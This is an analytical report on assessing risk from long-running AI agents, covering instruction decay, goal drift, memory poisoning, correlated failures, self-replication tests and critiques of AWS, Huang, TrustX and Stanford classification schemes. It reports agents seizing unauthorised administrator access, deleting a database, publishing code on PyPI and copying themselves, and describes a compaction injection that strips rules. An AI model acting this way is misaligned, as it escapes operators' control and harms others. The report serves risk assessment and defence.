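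Agents can also become less likely to follow instructions that are still in the context window. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had models investigate a simulated server fault under eight formatting rules, then asked for a report after different numbers of turns. The table gives results for Mistral Large 3.

| Turn | Obeyed the ban on bullet points | Included the required incident number |
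|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 100% |
| 10 | 53% | 100% |
| 16 | 33% | 100% |
| 25 | 20% | 100% |

The final request was the same each time, so harder questions did not cause the decline. Gamage found that the amount of text in the conversation predicted failures, but the number of turns did not. Other bans, including one on the word "however", held up much better, and Gemma 4 31B broke hardly any rules at any length. Nobody knows whether a ban on revealing passwords would weaken the way a ban on bullet points does. Gamage names this as the next experiment. *SEQUOR* (2026) also found that models followed instructions less accurately as simulated conversations grew, even with only one instruction to follow.

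### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent's earlier output becomes part of its input. If it misreads a customer's account number at step 10, it may find the wrong number in its own notes at step 50 and treat it as correct.

The same thing can happen when an error contains no useful information. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models only had to look up numbers and keep a running total, without any planning. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), accuracy on each step fell as the run continued, and errors already in the history made further errors more likely. Larger models had this problem too. It disappeared when models reasoned at length before answering.

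The decline depends on what each step requires. In the second paper's experiment, models reliably kept a written counter that they only had to increase by one.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that showing a model only its most recent turns helped it keep going for longer, while telling it to check its own work did not fully solve the problem. Compaction, which replaces earlier turns with a short summary, can remove old mistakes from the agent's view as well as old rules. An operator who turns it off to preserve the rules may therefore also preserve mistakes that make it harder for the agent to keep going.

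### Drift from the goal

Goal drift means an agent gradually pursues something other than its assigned goal. *Technical Report* (2025) tested it in simulated share trading, where agents first pursued a temporary goal and then had to return to their main one. They drifted more after a longer temporary phase. They drifted much less in a test that added as much text after the original instruction but without the same history of actions. The amount of text therefore did not explain the increase, and agents seem to have continued the pattern of their earlier behavior.

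Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Over 30 steps, with messages urging them to abandon their goal, all the newer models kept to it almost perfectly, and only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction.

In these handovers, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently got back to the main goal within ten steps after a temporary phase of 16 steps. After a 32-step phase, only GPT-5.1 did. Part of this difference may arise because the same mistake has a larger effect after a longer phase. Most of the models bought the right shares with new money but failed to sell the old ones, and a longer phase leaves more old shares. If an agent invested the same amount at every step, bought correctly for ten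 steps and never sold, the wrong shares would make up 62% of its portfolio after a 16-step phase and 76% after a 32-step one.

The experiment used ten runs per setting. Menon and colleagues found that the effect varied a good deal in a second simulation, set in a hospital emergency room. The most useful result for operators is that switching to a better model halfway through a job may not correct what has already gone wrong if the new model continues from the old one's record.

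### False and hostile information in storage

A restart clears the context window but not the agent's saved notes. Suppose a customer tells a support agent that refunds under $500 no longer need approval, and the agent saves this as company policy. The agent may act on that note in any later run that loads it, even if each run lasts only a minute.

Ding and colleagues describe several ways stored information causes harm later. Text that an attacker plants in one session can take effect long after it ends. An old note can override what the agent has just observed, because nothing marks the note as out of date. An agent that condenses its notes may lose the exact date or account number it needs for a later action. The survey explains these failures but doesn't measure how often they happen, so assessors can't use it to estimate how risk changes with run length. The risk probably depends more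 on how long the notes last and how many agents read them than on the length of any run.

Attackers can also use compaction to remove a rule. Chen inserted text into the material an agent was reading, telling the summarizing model to leave the rule out. A fixed version of this attack caused no more violations on average than ordinary compaction. A version that Chen optimized defeated every model, and it raised the violation rate from zero to 65% in one model that had resisted the fixed version. A longer run gives an attacker more opportunities, since the agent reads more outside text and the harness compacts the agent's context more often.

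### What a supervisor notices

None of these studies measures whether a person watches the first hour of a run more closely than the twentieth. Anthropic's usage figures show that people use automatic approval more often as they gain experience, but the figures compare sessions, not hours within a run. Lee and colleagues show what agents do when a user is quiet, but not how long real users take to become quiet.

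There is better evidence that signs of trouble become harder to see. Mistral Large 3's reports always contained the required incident number, even when the model used bullet points despite a ban. Gamage points out that audits often check for required outputs, so a supervisor could see a complete log from an agent that has stopped obeying its prohibitions. Salle and colleagues likewise found that task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed with more frequent compaction, even though rules were disappearing from the summaries. A supervisor who judges the run by its results would have no reason to intervene.

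OpenAI's monitor reviews whole runs for the same reason. A tired person approving commands one at a time is unlikely to connect one with another from six hours earlier. Software can do this more easily, although OpenAI has not published how often its monitor succeeds.

### Evidence that longer runs can help

A longer run also gives an agent time to find and fix its mistakes. Lee and colleagues gave three of their models a separate set of difficult optimization problems. Agents pressured to persist submitted a valid solution in 78.9% of runs, compared with 60.0% for agents without that pressure. The pressured agents also made about two and a half times as many tool calls. The researchers attribute the improvement to agents checking their work rather than searching better.

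The same pressure therefore improved the work and increased rule-breaking. So even if the rate of task failure falls, which Ord accepts and Zhao questions, incidents may not become rarer.

Newer models may also be better at retaining instructions. Most of the newer models Menon and colleagues tested did not drift without a bad example to follow, and Claude Opus 4.6 kept most of its rules through compaction. In Chen's tests, GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after ordinary compaction, and Gemini 3.5 Flash broke one in only 4% of runs. OpenAI says that training its model to remember instructions kept it aligned through longer runs, but gives no measurements.

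Some of this strength may come from the harness. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 53% of runs when Chen gave it a summary written by a DeepSeek model, compared with 7% when it wrote its own. An operator who uses a cheaper model for summaries could therefore lose the benefit of a careful agent.

### Separating time from difficulty and persistence

A company will probably find more incidents per hour in its 20-hour runs than in its one-hour runs, but this would not show that agents become more dangerous with time. Difficult tasks take longer and offer more ways to go wrong. Some runs are also long because the agent kept trying after it was blocked, and in those cases persistence causes both the length and the violation.

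No experiment here varies only the hours an agent runs in a real deployment. To do so, an operator could give the same agent the same risky request after one hour and after 20 hours of harmless work, with identical permissions and instructions. Gamage's experiment comes closest, and its results point to accumulated text rather than time. The NAVER study isolates persistence instead.

Until someone runs such a test, the mechanisms give some guidance on whether restarting an agent would lower its incident rate. The last column of this table is inferred from the mechanisms, not measured.

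| Change | What it mainly depends on | Likely effect of a restart with the original instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Lost instructions | Compactions and accumulated text | Restores the instructions |
| Repeated errors and goal drift | Mistakes in the visible history | Removes them, unless the new run reads the old record |
| Attempts to get past a block | The obstacle and the agent's tendency to persist | Ends the current attempt, but the agent may try again |
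| False or hostile notes | How long the notes last and who reads them | None while the notes remain |
| Fading attention | The supervisor's workload and habits | None, unless a person reviews the work at the restart |

An operator can record most of these causes directly. From a log of compactions, blocked actions and changes to stored notes, the operator would learn more about how a run is changing than from the run's start and stop times.

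## Checking for catastrophic outcomes

Expected loss is a good way to compare deployments if the operator can pay for the failures and learn from them, but not if a single incident could be enormous. Suppose one agent makes 20 billing errors a year at $500 each, while another has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. Both have an expected loss of $10,000 a year. The operator can cover the billing errors from its ordinary budget, but the $1 billion loss would bankrupt it, and most of the damage would fall on people who never accepted the risk.

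The small probability is also nearly impossible to check. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000 a year, the company would need about 300,000 disaster-free years, added up over many similar deployments. If the true probability were 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss would be $1 million a year, yet the company would still have a 99% chance of going ten years without a disaster.

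### Questions that override the score

The assessor should ask these questions separately from any score:

- Could the agent cause irreversible harm before a person or a separate system has to make a decision?
- Could the harm spread far beyond the operator, for example by cutting off a city's water?
- Could the agent make itself harder to stop, by copying itself, creating credentials or changing its own limits?
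- Could it copy or alter an AI model, or the code and data that produce the next one?
- Could many copies do the same harmful thing at once?

The first question needs a threshold because even routine actions, such as sending an email, can be irreversible. A workable threshold is harm that the operator could never compensate. If the answer to any question is yes, a low expected loss is not enough to approve the deployment. The assessor then has to trace the path from the permission to the harm and find out which steps agents have already taken elsewhere.

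A good safety score does not settle these questions. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) cataloged 40 benchmarks and ran twelve models on four of them. They found no evidence that those four benchmarks agreed on which models were safer; agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). They also found that the field tests outside threats, such as malicious text, far more than risks that arise within the agent.

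### Agents inside AI companies

An AI company's own agents may be able to access its models' weights, training code and computing clusters. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't recall that copy. A flaw in the training code can carry over into later models, and a cluster has enough machines to run a great many agents.

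According to figures published by Anthropic and reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (September 2026), about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude works fully autonomously. The figures don't include how many of these agents can reach weights or training code, which an assessor would need to know.

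The most direct path to severe harm involves a stolen model. Evidence on the later steps of this path comes mainly from tests such as *RepliBench*, a set of evaluations from 2025 that measure whether models can copy themselves.

| Step | Has it happened? |
|---|---|
| The company lets agents work in its research systems | Yes, routinely |
| Agents gain access that nobody gave them | Yes, when OpenAI's agents took administrator control of part of its research infrastructure |
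| An agent copies a model's weights out of the company | In tests, under simple security |
| The copy keeps running on outside machines | Models could start machines in tests, but struggled to set up lasting copies |
| The copy causes severe harm | Hypothetical |

A flawed successor model could do as much damage without anything leaving the company. Suppose an agent that prepares training data accidentally removes most examples of a model refusing dangerous requests. If reviewers miss the change, the company may train and release a flawed model, and customers may run thousands of copies. Agents already do this kind of work, but the rest of the scenario is hypothetical.

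On current evidence, deliberate sabotage is a less likely cause than an accidental flaw. Nexairi Mentis, a secondary source, reports that the UK's AISI tested four models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed cases of research sabotage. AISI attached significant caveats to the result, which doesn't rule out accidental flaws.

When many agents are running, people see very little of what they do. Mint reports that Anthropic's software flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to a person. A person might therefore never see a small change that an agent made to a dataset.

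### Agents that can act on critical infrastructure

There is less public evidence about agents that control power, water or hospital systems. Suppose a water company lets an agent set the chlorine dose at a treatment plant. A faulty sensor reports too little chlorine, so the agent keeps raising the dose. If the pump has a maximum dose that the agent can't change, the water stays safe and an engineer finds the fault in the morning. But if the agent can also change the maximum, overdosed water may reach homes before anyone tests it. An inventory might record that extra permission only as "pump settings", which wouldn't show that the agent can change the maximum.

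Agents have made comparable software errors in other settings. For example, one deleted PocketOS's database. The later steps, in which physical protection fails and people are harmed, remain hypothetical for AI agents.

An agent could also affect a utility without being deployed there, because utilities install software that other people write. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the institute found unusual data transfers from its research systems on July 28, during a routine cyber evaluation. The most serious incident, according to Lagonsin's *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (2026), was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The package that a Claude model published on PyPI went further, because 15 real systems ran it. Agents have tried to reach other systems through the software those systems install, and one succeeded on a small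 scale, but these incidents don't show that an agent could shut down a power grid.

Epoch AI, a research organization, reported three events in October 2026 in which agents probed its website during another organization's safety evaluation.

### When copies fail together

Copies of one model have the same weights, and often the same instructions and tools. If one copy misreads a date format, the others probably will too. A faulty update or a malicious web page can affect all of them on the same day. Agents that communicate can also spread an error or a plan, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

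The effect is easiest to see by comparing two extremes, in which the copies either fail independently or share one fault that affects all of them or none. At the assumed rate of 0.002 incidents per agent-hour, each copy has a 0.2% chance of causing an incident in an hour. The last column shows an hour so bad that one like it occurs only once every 500 to 1,000 hours.

| Copies | How they fail | Average incidents per hour | Chance of any incident in an hour | Incidents in a bad hour |
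|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Independently | 2 | 86% | About 8 |
| 1,000 | All together | 2 | 0.2% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Independently | 60 | Almost 100% | About 85 |
| 30,000 | All together | 60 | 0.2% | 30,000 |

The averages are identical, so an expected loss based on them would be too. With 30,000 independent copies, the operator has steady trouble and can hire people to deal with it. With a shared fault, nothing happens for three weeks on average, and then every copy fails in the same hour. If each incident takes down one server, the operator can recover from 85 of them but perhaps not from 30,000. (The rate is an assumption, not an estimate for Anthropic.)

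Correlation between copies' failures also weakens the evidence from a test run. Suppose 1,000 copies run for an hour without an incident. If they fail independently, the operator can be 95% confident that each copy's hourly chance of failure is below about 0.3%. If they fail together, the hour counts as only one trial, and at the same confidence level the chance could be as high as 95%.

Real deployments fall between the extremes. Reliability engineers often estimate what share of failures comes from a common cause. If common causes accounted for only 1% of the assumed failure rate, all 30,000 copies would still fail together about once every 50,000 hours, or roughly every six years.

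The public data do not show this share for AI agents. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic screened more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. That comes to over 21,000 blocked decisions, some of which may have been harmless. A monthly average cannot show whether they came one at a time or in bursts.

In AISI's July tests, actions outside the permitted scope were clustered. Lagonsin reports that AISI found 19 such actions across 122 runs of seven models, all in 10 of the runs. If the actions had been spread at random, they would have affected about 18 runs. But these figures do not show that separate copies fail together, because one forbidden step often leads to another within a run.

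### Self-replication

To calculate exposure, the assessor assumes that the operator decides how many copies run and when they stop. If an agent copies itself to machines outside the operator's control, the operator decides neither.

AISI worked backward from a successful self-replication to identify the steps it would require. An agent must obtain money or computing power, copy its weights out, install them on new machines and keep them running for a long time. RepliBench tests these abilities with 86 tasks. The five models in the 2025 study could rent cloud machines, write programs that spread themselves, and copy weights protected by simple security. They struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication, but were improving rapidly.

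An agent needs all four abilities to replicate, so it can pass most of the tasks and still fail. If the four steps are independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time at three of them and 5% of the time at the fourth will complete all four in about 3.6% of attempts (0.9³ × 0.05).

By December 2025, models' success rate on AISI's self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, partly because they had trouble getting and keeping access to new computers. It had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

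Those results are old for this field, but AISI's list of posts through late October 2026 includes no newer evaluation devoted to self-replication. A September post on the list reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such an attack is one way to run code on other people's machines. Renting a server is another, but it usually requires payment, and the Claude model that registered on PyPI failed to get any money.

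*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the copying step under easier conditions. Each of 21 older models and variants managed a service on a test cluster, with instructions to keep the service available while an automatic process kept shutting down its copies. Eighteen launched new copies in at least some runs. Only seven of the 21 ever reached the correct solution, which was to set up a separate service that the shutdowns did not affect. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 70% of runs.

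The agents already had permission to start programs on the cluster and had a ready-made package to run. They did not need to steal weights, pay for a server or avoid detection. Keeping the service running was also their assigned task, so the results do not show that the models would copy themselves for their own purposes.

One run shows how an agent could make too many copies by mistake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had set up a working replacement, but then it checked the original service, saw that it was still shrinking and created another replacement. If an operator lets an agent start copies, this kind of error is a concern even when no copy has escaped.

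Palisade, a research group, tested whether AI agents could replicate by breaking into other machines. According to Live in the Future, a secondary account, the targets had security holes that a competent administrator would have fixed, and hardware that could run a model. The researchers told the agents to replicate and let them run commands without review. Palisade calculated from the results that Claude Opus 4.6 could produce 13,000 copies in 12 hours under ideal conditions. It calls this figure an upper bound, not a forecast.

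The number of copies would have to double about every 53 minutes. The operator would have caused roughly 16,500 agent-hours instead of 12. At the assumed rate, that raises the expected number of incidents from 0.024 to about 33, not counting the break-ins. Limiting the original run would not reduce that number after the first copy escaped.

### What the EU Code and a developer's risk report cover

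The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. A bank or water company that only runs an agent has no duties under that chapter, however much access it gives the agent.

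The chapter covers models rather than complete AI systems, but companies that sign it recognize that a risk assessment should include, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software around the model and the computing power available to it. They also commit to brief evaluations throughout the model's life, at trigger points they choose. A trigger may be a change in "affordances", roughly what the model's surroundings let it do. New tools could therefore prompt a new evaluation even if the weights stay the same.

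Access to tools can also affect which models face the strictest rules. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists it among the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk, along with the number of users and scalability.

The law firm BCLP notes that the chapter's appendix lists a model's ability to evade human oversight as a source of risk. The firm adds that a company must report within two days if its model has led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Because this report follows the disruption, it helps limit the damage but can't prevent it.

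The chapter covers internal use because signatories' safety plans must take into account the models they are developing, selling "and/or using". But a company doesn't have to complete a full assessment until it is about to put a model on the market or certain other conditions apply. Before then, the model may do months of internal work with only the brief evaluations.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report addressed part of this risk. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company argued that the overall risk from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, so it also used a staff survey.

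METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It criticized the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR did not show that the risk was high, but the rise to 26% in Anthropic's later figures seems to strengthen its point about partial automation. A company that checks only whether a model can replace a researcher could miss agents taking over much of the work.

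Outsiders can't easily check such claims. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot measure how much AI speeds up AI development. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which would help.

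### The dispute over fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh et al., 2025) argues against building such agents at all. The alternative is graded permission, in which the operator restricts each action according to the harm it could do and lets the agent work freely within those limits.

Mitchell and colleagues rank systems on five levels. At the lowest level, the model has no influence on what the program does next. At the second it chooses between paths, at the third it selects tools, and at the fourth it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. Read literally, the highest level includes ordinary coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code. But elsewhere the paper defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition,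 a coding agent in a working sandbox would not be fully autonomous, and the two positions are much closer.

Their main premise is that risk rises as people give up control. They reviewed research, product marketing, industry surveys and news, and considered how autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy and safety. Without measuring the effects, they judged that risk increases with autonomy for nine values and that autonomy brings both risks and benefits for the other five. Lee and colleagues' experiment offers some support, since agents under pressure to persist broke fewer rules when a user was present. The premise is plausible for two agents with the same reach, but it is a poor basis for ranking agents whose reach differs, such as an unsupervised agent with only a calculator and a supervised one with many tools.

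Graded permission depends on a different premise, that the operator can identify and enforce the right limits. Hagverdiyev's narrow credentials worked, but he had chosen them by hand. OpenAI's network restrictions failed because of flaws the company did not know about. Mitchell and colleagues had already argued that developers can contain agents whose code they control, but an agent that writes its own code can create breaches they did not foresee.

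Graded permission is the better policy for an agent that processes invoices, because an occasional failure of its limits is tolerable. The case for refusing permission is much stronger if one failure could release a model's weights or let an agent remove its own limits. More capable models may also be better at finding flaws in those limits.

Mitchell and colleagues also claim to find no clear benefit in full autonomy, although they accept that some benefits, such as efficiency, can grow as autonomy increases. The relevant comparison is with an agent that does most of the work under some human control, and nobody has shown how much full autonomy would add to that. Anthropic's figures suggest that a company can benefit substantially from such agents, since Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research without working fully autonomously in any measured area.

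The paper describes a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. They needed both their own judgment and a second system without the same fault. A supervisor who asks a second copy of the same model to check the first lacks such a system, because both copies have the same faults.

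## Published schemes for classifying agent deployments

Once an assessor has traced an agent's reach, estimated its exposure and checked for catastrophic outcomes, the operator must still decide who has to approve the deployment and how closely to monitor it. A company with hundreds of agents can't make these decisions from scratch for each one. Several organizations have published schemes that use a few facts about an agent to assign it a level, a score or a list of controls.

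The schemes use different facts, and two invented deployments show how much this matters.

A payments company runs a fraud-detection agent that reads customers' payment records day and night, decides for itself which payments to investigate, and sends alerts to the fraud team. It can't block payments or change records. The team can switch it off but can't direct its investigations, and it has no planned end date.

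At another company, an engineer asks an agent to move one department's internal project records to a new database. The agent can read and change the records in both databases. The migration takes three weeks. The agent never asks for approval and contacts the engineer only if it gets stuck, although she can interrupt it at any time. The company could undo some of the agent's changes but not all.

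### Grading an agent by its independence

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts agents into five levels based only on the user's role. An operator (L1) plans the work, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator (L2) shares the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A consultant (L3) gives advice while the agent leads. An approver (L4) hears from the agent only when it is blocked or needs consent. An observer (L5) can only read the logs and switch the agent off.

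The monitoring agent belongs at L5 and the migration agent at L4, so the agent that can't change anything ranks above the one that can rewrite a database. The levels measure only independence, so an operator who used them to measure risk would put these two agents in the wrong order.

The essay describes L3 and L5 agents as working over long periods but doesn't specify a number of hours, and a longer run doesn't change an agent's level.

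A one-level difference may also mean little in practice. The essay compares an L5 agent that can earn money by itself with an L4 agent that needs a user's consent to do so. If the user only has to approve once, the two carry similar risks.

The essay proposes that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. To find an agent's level, the certifier would first run it on test tasks without a user and rate it L5 if it reached a set success rate. If it failed, the certifier would repeat the tests with more help from a user each round until it passed. This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, but an operator wants to know how much supervision it gets. A weak agent might need a consultant's advice to pass and so be rated L3, even if its operator leaves it unsupervised all day.

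*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a November 2025 post from Amazon Web Services (AWS), starts with an agent's autonomy and what AWS calls its agency, meaning what it may do. AWS illustrates its four scopes with an agent that arranges meetings.

| Scope | What the agent may do | Who starts it and approves changes | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: No agency | Read, in fixed steps | A person starts it and makes any changes | Finds free times, and the user books the meeting |
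| 2: Prescribed agency | Make changes | A person starts it and approves each change | Suggests a time and sends the invitation once the user agrees |
| 3: Supervised agency | Change several systems and choose its own tools | A person starts it, and it needs no further approval | Books the best time itself |
| 4: Full agency | Work across many systems | It starts itself and runs continuously | Sees in the notes of a meeting that six people agreed to meet again, and books it |

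The migration falls in Scope 3. The monitor doesn't fit neatly into any scope, since its read-only access suggests Scope 1 and its continuous, self-directed work suggests Scope 4. The choice of scope affects which controls apply to it. Scope 1 controls assume a fixed workflow, which the monitor doesn't have, while Scope 4 controls include automatic containment of an agent that behaves abnormally.

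AWS says Scope 3 agents may keep memory across extended sessions, and its shorter overview, *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, describes Scope 4 agents as running complex operations over extended periods. But Scope 4 also requires the agent to start its own work, so a migration that a person started stays in Scope 3 whether it takes three minutes or three weeks. A two-minute job that a timer starts every night already has one of the features of Scope 4.

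### Separating permission from autonomy

In *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (2025), Ken Huang raises two objections to AWS's scopes. Huang co-chairs an AI safety working group at the Cloud Security Alliance, the industry body that published the essay.

He first objects to the name "No agency" for Scope 1. A read-only agent may still decide which sources to search and how to combine what it finds, and it could map a company's data for an attacker. He would call the scope "Read-Only Limited Agency" instead.

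His more important objection is that AWS combines permission and autonomy in a single scale from 1 to 4. The scale can't separate an agent that can only read but never waits for approval from one that can write but needs approval for every change, even though the two pose different risks.

Huang is right about the scopes, because agency and autonomy rise together in them, from none to limited, high and full. AWS defines the two separately and notes that an agent may have much of one and little of the other, but the scopes cover only four of the 16 combinations that four levels of each would make. AWS's own calendar example doesn't fit the steady rise well, because the agent in Scope 4 does no more to anyone's calendar than the one in Scope 3. Elsewhere on its security blog, AWS describes the matrix as a way to match controls to a system's "autonomy level".

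His alternative is a grid with permission on one axis and what AWS calls autonomy (he labels it "agency") on the other. Each axis runs from 1 to 3, and the risk score is the product of the two values.

| | Low autonomy: a person makes most decisions | Medium autonomy: a person approves high-risk actions | High autonomy: people review actions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 1A: 1 × 1 = 1 | 1B: 1 × 2 = 2 | 1C: 1 × 3 = 3 |
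| Write-only | 2A: 2 × 1 = 2 | 2B: 2 × 2 = 4 | 2C: 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Read/write | 3A: 3 × 1 = 3 | 3B: 3 × 2 = 6 | 3C: 3 × 3 = 9 |

Huang assigns standard controls to agents that score 1 or 2 and enhanced monitoring to those that score 3 or 4. The organization's leadership has to approve agents that score 6, and at 9 Huang adds AI-powered oversight and continuous validation.

The grid fills the gap in AWS's scopes by giving the monitor its own cell, 1C. One of Huang's examples is almost the same agent, and he suggests controls that suit it, such as a limit of 100,000 queries an hour and an alert when one session opens more than 50,000 customer records. The migration goes in 3C, with a score of 9.

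Multiplication also makes some sense, because permission to write should matter more when nobody checks the agent. In the grid, moving from read-only to read/write adds 2 points at low autonomy and 6 at high autonomy.

But the product combines the two sides into one number again. The monitor scores 3, and so does a read/write agent in 3A that needs a person's decision for nearly everything. An operator who sorts agents by score would treat them alike, although the monitor might leak customer records and the read/write agent might corrupt them.

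The score also contradicts Huang's own judgment. He writes that his fraud agent's read-only access makes it "inherently lower risk" than a write agent that needs approval, but his scoring gives the fraud agent (1C) a 3 and the write agent (2A) a 2.

The contradiction arises because the numbers 1, 2 and 3 show only an order. Nothing establishes that writing is twice as risky as reading. If Huang had scored read-only, write-only and read/write as 1, 4 and 5, the order would be the same, but 2A would score 4 and rank above 1C. The ranking of these two agents therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

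Assessors may also disagree about which row an agent belongs in. Huang classifies a configuration agent as write-only because it doesn't read sensitive application data, although it must read configuration files to find out what has changed. An assessor who took the labels literally would move it from 2B to 3B, which would raise its score from 4 to 6 and require leadership approval.

The grid doesn't account for how much an agent can access, so an agent that edits one folder falls in the same cell as one that edits every database in the company. Huang lists how critical the systems are and how sensitive the data is as further considerations, but they don't change the score.

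Run duration doesn't change it either. Huang counts continuous operation as a sign of high autonomy but otherwise mentions time only in the controls. The configuration agent's permission to write to production systems expires after four hours, so the three-week migration would need 126 permissions in a row.

### Adding more dimensions

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* avoids some of these gaps by scoring twelve dimensions. They include autonomy, the systems an agent reaches, what it may do there, how far harm could spread, whether people can reverse it, how sensitive the data are and how long the agent remembers things. Each dimension scores 1, 2 or 3. The assessor also records the agent's level from L1 to L5, and the framework calculates the average of the twelve scores. The rule for the final tier is:

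- Tier 1 (low risk): every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- Tier 2 (medium risk): the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. L3 or L4 autonomy also lifts a borderline case to this tier.
- Tier 3 (high risk): any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at L5.

As the scheme is written, averaging can't help separate low from medium risk, although the paper says it does. If every dimension scores 1, the average is 1, so requiring an average below 1.5 adds nothing. If the average is 1.5 or higher, at least one dimension must score 2 or 3, which already puts the agent in Tier 2 or 3. The highest score always determines the tier, unless the agent is at L5.

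The paper's examples confirm this. A knowledge assistant averages only 1.17 but is in Tier 2 because it scores 2 for memory and for data. A decision-support system averages 1.42 but is in Tier 3 because of a single score of 3, for sensitive data.

Tier 1 is almost impossible to reach under this rule. Twelve dimensions with three possible scores each give 3¹², or 531,441, combinations. Only one, a score of 1 on every dimension, gives Tier 1. Another 4,095 give Tier 2, and the remaining 527,345 (99.2%) give Tier 3. Real deployments aren't spread evenly over these combinations, but none of the paper's seven examples reaches Tier 1 either. One example is a tool that only suggests code as a programmer types. The paper's table of coding assistants lists Tier 1 as the expected tier for such a tool, but the scoring puts it in Tier 2.

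In response to the possible objection that its rule is too strict, the paper argues that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. This principle is good for catastrophic outcomes but less suitable for choosing everyday controls. Tier 3 calls for outside validation, regulatory reporting and perhaps board approval, and a company that followed the rule faithfully might have to seek that approval for a question-and-answer tool.

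A single scoring error can change an agent's tier when one score decides it. Suppose an agent should score 2 on all twelve dimensions, and an assessor has a 5% chance of scoring each one too high, independently of the others. The chance that the agent is wrongly placed in Tier 3 is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

One of the paper's examples appears to score transaction agents too low on authority to act. The paper describes these agents as able to execute financial actions but gives them a 1, the score for "read-only or advisory" agents. The rubric gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions. Changing the score from 1 to 3 would move these agents from Tier 2 to Tier 3.

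The monitor is in Tier 3, both for its autonomy and for the customers' data. The migration could be in Tier 2. It changes internal records that aren't especially sensitive, the company can partly reverse the changes, and the engineer can step in, so each of these dimensions scores 2.

Whether the engineer can intervene is debatable, however. The rubric gives 2 for autonomy if a person can intervene, and 3 if the agent works without real-time oversight. A three-week run lasts 504 hours, and an engineer who works 40 hours a week is present for 120 of them. The rubric doesn't cover an agent that someone watches for about a quarter of the time, and the tier depends on whether that agent scores 2 or 3.

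Long runs raise a similar problem for the memory score. An agent that remembers only its current session scores 2, and one with long-term memory scores 3. If the migration counts as a single session, its agent scores 2 despite keeping its notes for three weeks, while an agent that carries a note from one ten-minute session to the next could score 3.

Two dimensions, memory and "temporal coupling", are close to duration, but neither measures hours. Temporal coupling ranges from isolated actions through chains of steps to continuous feedback loops. An extension for coding assistants includes a deployment type for agents that run workflows of 30 minutes or more, but this type doesn't affect the tier. According to the paper, its scores depend on the assessor's interpretation, and a single assessment can't capture later drift. The paper recommends a new assessment when capabilities, tools or context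 change.

Stanford University's *Know Your Risks* sorts AI systems into Low, Moderate and High risk by their data, actions, influence on decisions and independence. It also divides agents into those that work for one individual, within the university's internal processes, or with people outside the university. Low-risk systems need a completed checklist and an owner who keeps reassessing them. High-risk systems also need human oversight, an annual review and a tested kill switch.

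The tiers overlap because a system belongs to a tier if it meets "any of the following" criteria. If Stanford ran a similar monitor on its own financial data, it would be Low because it can only read, Moderate because it analyzes internal business data, and High because it works across important systems without human oversight. Choosing the highest tier would be sensible, but the page has no instruction to do so. Read literally, the Low tier also includes any read-only agent, regardless of the data it reads.

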